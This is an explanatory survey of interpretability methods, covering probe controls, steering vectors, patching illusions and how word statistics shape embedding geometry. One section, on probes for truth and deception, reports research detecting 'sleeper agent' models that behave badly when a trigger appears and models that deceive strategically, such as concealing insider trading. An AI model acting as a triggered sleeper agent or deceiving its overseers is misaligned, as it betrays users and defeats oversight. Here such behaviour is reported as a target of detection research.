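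The hypothesis predicts the second result, but so does any theory in which something unmeasured affects steering. Maps of individual texts are more specific evidence. Gao and colleagues optimised a series of steering vectors for one text, used principal component analysis to define an axis and a plane, and measured how well the model produced the target text at points around the axis. The sectors where steering worked well or badly stayed in nearly the same places as the steering strength increased. In these maps, only the stability of the sectors supports the hypothesis, because principal component analysis will find an axis and a plane in almost any data. The proof also leaves open whether other information about a text, such as which concepts are active in it, could identify the right sector before steering.

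## Does a readable direction show what the model uses?

Researchers usually train a probe on a model's activations to find out which concepts are active in a text. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the concept, because later layers may not use it, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels. Changing the model's output by steering doesn't prove it either, because the added vector can work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

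### Probes and random labels

Probing spread from about 2015 and, according to Barez and colleagues, flourished between 2016 and 2019. In 2016, Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers, and Adi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a single vector representing the sentence. Others soon reported high accuracy for parts of speech, verb tense and many other properties.

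Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, explained why high accuracy is weak evidence. If an activation preserves everything in the text, a powerful enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from it. To measure this, they gave every word one random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Grammar doesn't help with this, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. A probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo.

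| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was as accurate as the linear one, but it learned random labels almost as well as real ones. In another task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, it did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Linzen's baselines had similarly reversed a ranking of word vectors.

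Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The control is therefore a rather trivial task that rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that activations can't contain random labels. If an activation identifies the word, it also contains the word's random label, because that label depends only on the word. The paper's own probe, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests suggested it was unusually selective.

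Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how easily a probe learns a property. Their measure is the length of the message needed to send the property's labels to someone who already has the activations. The labels are sent in batches. After each batch, the sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. If the property is easy to read, the probe soon predicts well and the message is short. Random labels take longer to learn, so they produce a longer message.

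A good control depends on what shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will let the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control for this, the paper also shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

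A probe can also succeed without using a direction. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, replaced sentence vectors made from GloVe with random vectors of the same length. On the same scale, the score for predicting how many words a sentence has fell from 0.948 to 0.548. Randomising the vectors' lengths as well lowered it to 0.500. So a little of the information was in the vectors' lengths, which cosine similarity ignores.

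### Removing a property and watching the model

None of these controls tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT's last layer and measuring how well the model still predicted words. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues had applied to gender. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

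| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

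Probes could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information from the model did not hurt its performance. Coarse parts of speech were also easy to read, and removing them reduced performance by 32 points, compared with less than 5 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), though six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

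The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 of them leaves only 30, and deleting random ones did nearly as much damage. To check whether they had removed more than the intended property, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the property's true value and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

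This experiment doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. So the model may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance can't prove that a model ignores a property, because the model may store the same information elsewhere.

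### Probes for truth and deception

Truth is harder to probe than grammar because it correlates with many other properties, such as being familiar, widely believed and likely to appear in print. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark collected simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and found a direction in LLaMA models that separates the true from the false. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others. Moving activations along the direction also made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Difference-of-means directions affected the output more than those from ordinary trained probes.

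The same year, Levinstein and Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that earlier truth probes failed in very basic ways. A probe trained on plain statements did badly on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). Let $t$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $p$ be 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. They found that activations vary roughly as

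$$h = t\,g + t\,p\,k$$

where $g$ is a general truth direction and $k$ is one whose meaning flips under negation. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the direction $g + k$. If $g$ and $k$ are at right angles, its score on a negated statement is $t(\|g\|^2 - \|k\|^2)$. This is zero when the two vectors are equally long and has the wrong sign when $k$ is longer. Training on both kinds of statement lets the probe separate $g$ from $k$.

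Farquhar and colleagues raised a deeper problem in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They examined a method that looks for a model's knowledge without labels. It completes each question once with "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ that minimise

$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second rewards confidence. But a probe can reach a loss of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it ends in the word "banana". It only has to set $p_+ = 1$ and $p_- = 0$ when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The loss therefore can't distinguish knowledge from any other such property. In experiments, adding irrelevant words to the prompts made the probes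 detect those words instead of the answers.

Later probes have often generalised well as detectors. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears, such as a date in 2024. The probe was the difference between the model's average activations for contrasting answers, such as "yes" and "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" It ranked triggered texts above normal ones more than 99% of the time, although its training examples included neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. But MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the result is good evidence that the probe works as a detector, but weak evidence that its direction represents "danger".

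Naturally occurring deception is a harder test. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers, but they still considered it inadequate as a robust defence. *Liars' Bench* (2025), which covers a wider range of lies, found that existing detectors systematically missed some kinds, especially lies that can't be recognised from the conversation alone. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend probes for detection and for choosing what to investigate, but advise against using them to judge a model's safety.

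### How reading and steering fit together

An obvious next step is to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues credit Giulianelli and colleagues with doing this first, in 2018. Park and colleagues worked out when a direction for reading a concept also yields one for steering it. A concept's word offsets, such as queen minus king, share a direction $g$, which also serves as a probe. Steering requires a vector $s$ that raises the concept without changing others.

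Adding $s$ to a last-layer activation changes the log odds between two words by the dot product of $s$ with their offset. So $s$ has to satisfy

$$s \cdot g > 0, \qquad s \cdot g' = 0$$

for the offset $g'$ of every concept that can vary independently of the first. The vector $g$ itself often fails the second condition. Take four invented output vectors: king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), *roi* (1, 1) and *reine* (2, 1), the last two being the French words for king and queen. The gender offset is (1, 0) in both languages, and the language offset is (1, 1) for both genders. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises those of *roi* over "king" by 1, so the model drifts into French. Adding (1, −1) raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

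To find such a vector without listing every other concept, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, independent concepts are uncorrelated. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together, then

$$s = C^{-1} g, \qquad \langle g, g' \rangle = g^{T} C^{-1} g'$$

The second formula is their causal inner product. For the four words,

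$$C = \tfrac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the right steering direction. The causal inner product of the gender and language offsets is zero, although their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.71. So the reading and steering vectors differ numerically, and the matrix $C^{-1}$ turns one into the other. A family of inner products meets the requirements, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest without a principle that singles it out.

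They also explain how a trained probe can pick up the wrong feature even at this layer. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could learn to rely on whether a text is in French, whereas the word offset would not. When they tested offsets on random Wikipedia passages, the offset from French to Spanish words separated the two languages, but the male-to-female offset did not.

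In the last layer, the model uses nearly all the information a probe can read, because it computes its word scores directly from that layer's activation. In earlier layers, much of what a probe can read may never affect the output.

### Different vectors, the same behaviour

Suppose that the later layers read only the first coordinate of an activation. The steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have exactly the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20. An experimenter who looks only at the output can't tell which is the model's "real" direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general claim. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the model's word scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the slope of every word's score along every coordinate.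 If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the same holds for any multiple of $v_0$. Their proposition says that infinitely many vectors with different directions are then indistinguishable from $v$ by their effects.

The algebra is correct, but $v_0$ must be invisible for every prompt, because the matrix $J$ depends on the prompt. If the later layers read only the first coordinate for some prompts and only the second for others, no direction is invisible for all prompts. The argument also holds only while the effects of steering stay close to linear.

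Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the claim on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They built each steering vector from 50 contrast pairs, added a random vector of length one at right angles to it, and had classifiers score the resulting texts. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. They also compared each steering vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but $d$ never exceeded 0.26.

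These results need careful interpretation. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 gave similar scores ($d = 0.19$), but that would also happen if neither vector changed sentiment much. In a test of different kinds of prompt, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like those used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but $d$ is already divided by the spread of the scores, so noise alone shouldn't make it larger on average.

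The word scores are more informative than the trait scores. The researchers added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. If the later layers did not respond to it, the word scores would not change. For formality, steering moved Qwen's word scores by 43.7, and the added vector moved them by a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the added vector moved them further than steering did. In Llama, it moved them 54% to 84% as far as steering did. The paper stresses that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores more than adding a perpendicular one did. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, so if the model responded equally to all directions, adding the vector should move the scores about 0.71 times as far as the replacement. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

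So the experiments show that very different vectors can receive similar scores for one trait, which is less surprising than if they had the same effect on the model. A trait score is a single number, and for small changes it depends only on how far the vector extends along one direction, the score's gradient. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, we can then change the vector in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score, so reporting only the target trait leaves nearly all of the ambiguity in place. Each additional output that must stay the same reduces this ambiguity. In Park and colleagues' theory, holding enough other concepts fixed determines the steering vector completely, apart from its length.

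The estimate of how much of the space is invisible has a separate problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the dimensions along which activations varied over 200 prompts and found 57 to 63 in Llama. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 independent directions, so at least 95% of Llama's space would look empty whatever the model did. They also acknowledge that they haven't confirmed that later layers ignore the directions along which activations didn't vary. Adding a vector along a direction can have a large effect even if activations never vary along it.

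### Interventions through dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden units, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is $x$. The first unit contains $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would strongly affect the output. Only the third unit passes $x$ to the output.

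Now run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in the activation for 5, which is (5, 0, 5), along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch spreads this difference over the first two units:

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had copied the third unit. The patch read the number from a unit that has no effect on the output and wrote it to one that is normally inactive.

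They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Each sentence introduced two people, such as Mary and John, then described John giving something away. The model had to name Mary as the recipient. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. This method trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed.

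| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward network, layer 8 | −8% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that can't affect the output | 0% |

Patching the whole network slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this reduction depended on a component that can't change the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the patch had created a new pathway instead of finding an existing one.

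Developers of the search method disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They see such cases as a normal result of how networks spread information over many units. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer in this task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

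Wu and colleagues also applied the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they removed the part of this direction that can't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8. By their account, the test would therefore misclassify a genuine direction as an illusion. But the output was low because removing part of the direction shortened it, and patching along a shortened vector transfers too little. Scaling the vector back to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did, gives hidden activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction passes in the same way, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

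### When a part has more effect than the whole

The figures for GPT-2 have another odd feature, which is that one direction had more effect than the whole activation containing it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this is common and explain it. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two activations and $w$ the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length one has the effect

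$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching everything. If $w = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (3, -1)$, patching everything has an effect of 2, patching only the first axis has an effect of 3, and patching only the second has an effect of −1. One direction has a larger effect than the full patch exactly when the combined effect of the remaining directions is negative. In this example, the largest effect of any single direction is about 3.24, and a training method that rewards larger effects will tend to find that direction.

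In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the usual version of distributed alignment search found a direction in the last activation before the output. Patching only that direction had three times the effect of patching the whole activation. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole activation. In earlier layers, the usual version also produced effects at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. A larger effect is therefore poor evidence that a method has isolated a concept more cleanly.

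### What an intervention adds to a probe

The toy network makes it easy to compare the tests. In the table, the input is 1, so the output is 1 before any change.

| Direction | Can a probe read the input from it? | Output after adding 1 along it | After patching from 5 | After removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | No | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | Yes | 2 | 5 | 0 |
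| Mixture of first and second | Yes | 2.41 | 5 | 0 |

Interventions improve on probing because they can distinguish the first unit from the third, which rules out information that the rest of the network ignores. But steering alone would favour the second unit, which the network never uses. A steering vector trained to raise the output as much as possible for its length would point along (0, 2, 1), mainly towards that unit. The difference of means between inputs would be a multiple of (1, 0, 1), which leaves out the silent second unit but includes the first, which the rest of the network ignores. Patching and removal rule out the first two units, but the mixture passes every test that the third unit passes.

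In so small a network, the distinction between them may not be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the coordinates makes the mixture take the role of the third unit. A real model's division into layers, attention heads and feed-forward networks provides a less arbitrary frame of reference, and evidence about these components can help where tests of a single direction can't. In GPT-2, for example, earlier work had identified attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that write the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that read it. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the residual stream between the two groups. Intervening on it removed 140.7% of the model's preference for the right name, reversing the preference on average, and still removed 127.5% without the part that the later test treats as inert. A second direction, calculated from what the reading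 heads respond to and without training on the model's answers, removed 111.5%.

The trained direction still had more effect than patching the whole residual stream, which removed 123.6%, so its exact strength may be partly due to the training objective. But in this case the researchers knew before they intervened which components wrote the information and which read it. Most steering studies have only the vector and the change in behaviour, which show that the model responds to the vector but not whether it uses that direction without steering.

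## How much of the geometry comes from word statistics?

Word2vec learns only from how often each pair of words occurs close together, so a gender direction in its embeddings can only be a pattern in those counts. A language model trains on whole passages, so its directions could reflect more than such counts. But simple counts can reproduce several of the best-known shapes that researchers have found in language models.

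### From counts to parallel offsets

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out in 2014 which numbers skip-gram learns. For every real pair of neighbours, negative sampling draws $k$ random words. The program therefore meets word $w$ with neighbour $c$ in real pairs at a rate of $p(w,c)$, and in random pairs at a rate of $k\,p(w)\,p(c)$. Its best estimate of the chance that such a pair is real is

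$$\sigma(v_w \cdot v'_c) = \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w,c) + k\,p(w)\,p(c)}$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Solving for the score gives

$$v_w \cdot v'_c = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} - \log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which linguists had used since 1990 to measure how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. So word2vec approximately factorises a table of PMI values into word vectors and context vectors.

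Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" removes $k$ and $p(c)$:

$$(v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}}) \cdot v'_c = \log\frac{p(c \mid \text{king})}{p(c \mid \text{queen})}$$

Here are some invented counts of how often four words occur near each of the four analogy words.

| | he | she | throne | street | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 | 200 |
| queen | 10 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 100 |
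| man | 400 | 100 | 10 | 490 | 1,000 |
| woman | 100 | 400 | 10 | 490 | 1,000 |

"He" makes up 40% of the neighbours of "king" and 10% of those of "queen", a ratio of 4. For "she", "throne" and "street", the ratios are 1/4, 1 and 1. "Man" and "woman" give the same four ratios, even though "king" is twice as common as "queen" while "man" and "woman" are equally common. The offsets king − queen and man − woman therefore have the same dot products with the four context vectors, namely the natural logs of the ratios (1.39, −1.39, 0 and 0). If the context vectors span the space, the two offsets must be equal. The GloVe paper had conjectured that matching ratios produce analogies, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved it for skip-gram when the factorisation is exact.

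The pattern breaks easily in real text. For example, "queen" occurs near "bee" and "woman" rarely does, so the king–queen offset has a component that the man–woman offset lacks.

The factorisation isn't exact either. With five random words per real pair, Levy and Goldberg's 500-dimensional vectors were 36% away from the best possible value of the training objective, and their 1,000-dimensional vectors were 7% away. When the vectors can't fit every pair, training fits frequent pairs better because errors on them count more. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this is why word2vec did better on analogy questions than a standard factorisation, which weights all pairs equally.

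### Why would the ratios match?

The derivation moves the puzzle from vectors to text, since something has to make the ratios match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, tried to derive the geometry from the model of text they later used for word senses, in which a slowly drifting topic vector $c$ makes words likelier when their vectors point towards it. The chance that $w$ and $w'$ occur together is then an average over topics:

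$$p(w, w') \approx \frac{1}{Z^2}\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[e^{(v_w + v_{w'})\cdot c}\right] \approx \frac{1}{Z^2}\, e^{\|v_w + v_{w'}\|^2 / 2d}$$

The second step holds because the dot product of a fixed vector with a random direction in $d$ dimensions is roughly normally distributed. Dividing the joint probability by the two words' individual probabilities leaves only the cross term, so the PMI is about $v_w \cdot v_{w'}/d$.

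The errors in this formula can be larger than the gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy. Arora and colleagues argue that fitting a few hundred coordinates to a much larger table averages out much of the error. This would explain why vectors with fewer dimensions often do better on analogies.

But the normaliser $Z$ is nearly the same for every topic only if the word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues found that their vectors were spread fairly evenly. Korchinski and colleagues object that an even spread would make the main eigenvalues of the PMI table equal, whereas in real text they vary widely. The theory also doesn't give words any attributes, such as gender, that would make the ratios match.

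Ethayarajh and colleagues took a geometric route. Under certain assumptions, they showed that the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) + \log p(x, y)$$

rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have the same length, so every pair in an exact analogy must have the same value of this quantity. The four words must also lie in one plane. On Wikipedia, the quantity had a correlation of about 0.5 with closeness, and relations whose pairs varied more in it had lower analogy accuracy (a correlation of −0.70).

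| Relation | Typical number of times a pair occurs together | Variance of the quantity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known capitals | 3,436.5 | 0.345 | 95.4% |
| US cities and states | 4,483 | 2.979 | 74.4% |
| Comparatives | 194.5 | 1.160 | 87.2% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.008 | 9.2% |

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the failure on currencies to rarity, because word2vec fits rare word pairs less accurately. Frequency can't be the only cause, though, because city-state pairs occur together most often but still do worse than comparatives.

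Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, looked for a cause in meaning. They proposed that an analogy holds when two pairs of words paraphrase each other, so that text containing both "king" and "woman" has the same surrounding words as text containing both "man" and "queen". Suppose that "king" and "woman" occur independently of each other, both overall and near any given word $c$. Then

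$$\log\frac{p(c \mid \text{king, woman})}{p(c)} = \text{PMI}(\text{king}, c) + \text{PMI}(\text{woman}, c)$$

If the same is true of "man" and "queen", and the two pairs are paraphrases, the two sums are equal for every $c$. Rearranging gives king − man + woman = queen. When the conditions hold only partly, the theory includes explicit terms for the resulting error. It also has the advantage of needing no assumption about how vectors spread through space.

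Fournier and Dunbar measured those errors in a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs they needed occurred together within a window of five words, so the paraphrase error was undefined for most analogies. For the rest, they ranked all 100 million pairs of frequent words by how well each paraphrased the first pair, and the true partner typically ranked in the millions. The sample was small, and estimates for three words at once are noisy. But vectors trained on the same sample with the same window did about as well on analogies as expected, so whatever makes the analogies work must be detectable in that text.

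Since real offsets are only weakly parallel, any proof of exact parallelograms explains an idealised version of the result.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues begin with the attributes. Their model codes each of a word's yes-or-no attributes as 1 or −1. In its simplest version, attribute $k$ multiplies the rate at which two words occur together by $1 + s_k$ if they agree on it and by $1 - s_k$ if they don't. The PMI is then

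$$\text{PMI}(i, j) = \text{constant} + \sum_k \gamma_k\, a_{ik}\, a_{jk}, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac12 \log\frac{1 + s_k}{1 - s_k}$$

where $a_{ik}$ is word $i$'s value for attribute $k$. The sum is a dot product of two vectors that have one coordinate, $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,a_{ik}$, for each attribute. If $s$ is 0.5 for gender and 0.8 for royalty, the vectors are:

- king (0.74, 1.05)
- queen (−0.74, 1.05)
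- man (0.74, −1.05)
- woman (−0.74, −1.05)

King − man + woman equals queen exactly.

Each attribute corresponds to an eigenvector of the PMI table, a pattern across words that changes only in scale when multiplied by the table. An embedding with few dimensions keeps only the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which correspond to the strongest attributes.

The logarithm matters for larger embeddings. Without it, the factors for gender and royalty multiply, which creates an extra term for their combination and so a third coordinate. This coordinate is 0.63 for king and woman and −0.63 for man and queen, so king − man + woman gives 1.90, far from queen's value. The combination has a smaller eigenvalue than either attribute, so only larger embeddings include it. The model therefore predicts that adding dimensions eventually damages analogies based on the raw ratios but not those based on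 their logarithms (PMI). With a vocabulary of 10,000 words from Wikipedia, vectors from the logarithms did better on the standard analogy questions than vectors from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off at high dimension.

The model also fits a stranger result from 2020. Chiang and colleagues removed from a corpus every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as king and queen, and the analogies still worked. In the model, eight attributes give 256 possible words, and deleting the pairs that differ only in gender changes one entry in each word's row of 256. The other entries still separate the royal men from the royal women. When Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding entries of the Wikipedia table to zero, analogy accuracy barely fell.

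Word counts therefore carry more information than the phrase "just word counts" suggests. The offset between "king" and "queen" reflects how each word relates to thousands of others, and doesn't depend on sentences that mention both. A single hidden attribute can organise all those relations.

The model is still a large simplification, because it assumes that attributes act independently and that each word has one meaning. Korchinski and colleagues added noise and removed most of the possible words, and analogies still worked in both cases. But they measured success by analogy accuracy. A harder test would be whether realistic noise makes the model's offsets only weakly parallel, as real offsets are.

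### Circles, maps and family trees

Not every attribute is a yes-or-no matter. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extended the theory to time and place. If the rate at which two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are, moving every month forward by one leaves the table unchanged. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves. The two slowest place month $m$ at

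$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

which is a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia as well as in the internal representations of a large language model. The same kind of table thus gives a line for gender and a circle for months, so a circle doesn't need a different explanation from a direction.

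Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. Karkada and colleagues proved that a linear probe can recover such coordinates by combining the slow waves, and confirmed this by recovering calendar years from the Wikipedia word vectors. A successful probe for a map or a timeline is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything beyond which words tend to occur together.

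As with analogies, the circle survived when Karkada and colleagues erased all the month–month entries from a table of 25,000 words. The 1,000-dimensional vectors still arranged the months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") in the right circular order. The information came from seasonal words such as "ski", which occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach", which occurs more with "August". A handful of such words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

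Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same reasoning to categories. Suppose "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" each have an association of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other word in their branch and 0.2 with words in the other branch. The pattern separating animals from plants has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, and the one separating birds from fish has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Broad distinctions therefore come before finer ones. Nava and Wyart sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations. They found this order both in word2vec vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, where the match was much better than with shuffled words.

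Nava and Wyart then repeated the test that Park and colleagues had used for hierarchies, which looks for a right angle between the vector for a broad category and the step to a narrower one. They built vectors using only a fitted curve of how the association between words falls with distance in the tree. These vectors also gave nearly right angles, and the pattern disappeared when the parent category was replaced with a random one. The controls that Park and colleagues ran in response to critics therefore show that the pattern isn't just an effect of high dimension, but word statistics could still explain it. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism".

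A model may still use geometry that comes from word statistics. Karkada and colleagues trace circles in the geometry to word counts, but they also cite evidence that models compute with those circles. Writers mention "ski" near "December" because of the weather, so a direction that comes from word counts can still track something real about the world.

### What carries over to language models

These proofs concern word2vec-style vectors, and several of their assumptions hold only in part for a language model.

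| Assumption | word2vec | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The score is a dot product of two learned vectors | Yes | At the last layer |
| The scores fit counts of nearby word pairs | Approximately | No, they fit the next token given all the text before it |
| Each word has one vector | Yes | Input and output vectors only, not activations |

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* replaces the second assumption. In its model, a text fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The values of all the concepts together determine the next word. The paper gives two separate reasons for parallel offsets.

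The first is the ratio argument again. If the odds of female to male are the same in every text that leaves gender open, all the male–female offsets have the same dot product with the activations for those texts. The offsets are then parallel, at least within the space those activations span. This holds when concepts are independent, a strong condition for real language because gender is correlated with occupation and much else.

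The second reason comes from training. Let $\Delta$ be the offset from "king" to "queen", and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the activations for texts that fix the gender as female and male. The model should find "queen" far likelier after the first and "king" far likelier after the second, so a simplified version of its loss is

$$e^{-\Delta \cdot f_1} + e^{\Delta \cdot f_0}$$

Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of $f_1$ to $\Delta$ and subtracts some multiple of $f_0$. The offset from "man" to "woman" moves along the same two vectors. Both offsets keep growing, so their starting points matter less and less. The paper proves that the cosine similarity between the offsets approaches 1. The proof holds the activations fixed, which real training doesn't do. But in simulations, linear structure also appeared when the concepts depended on each other in random ways.

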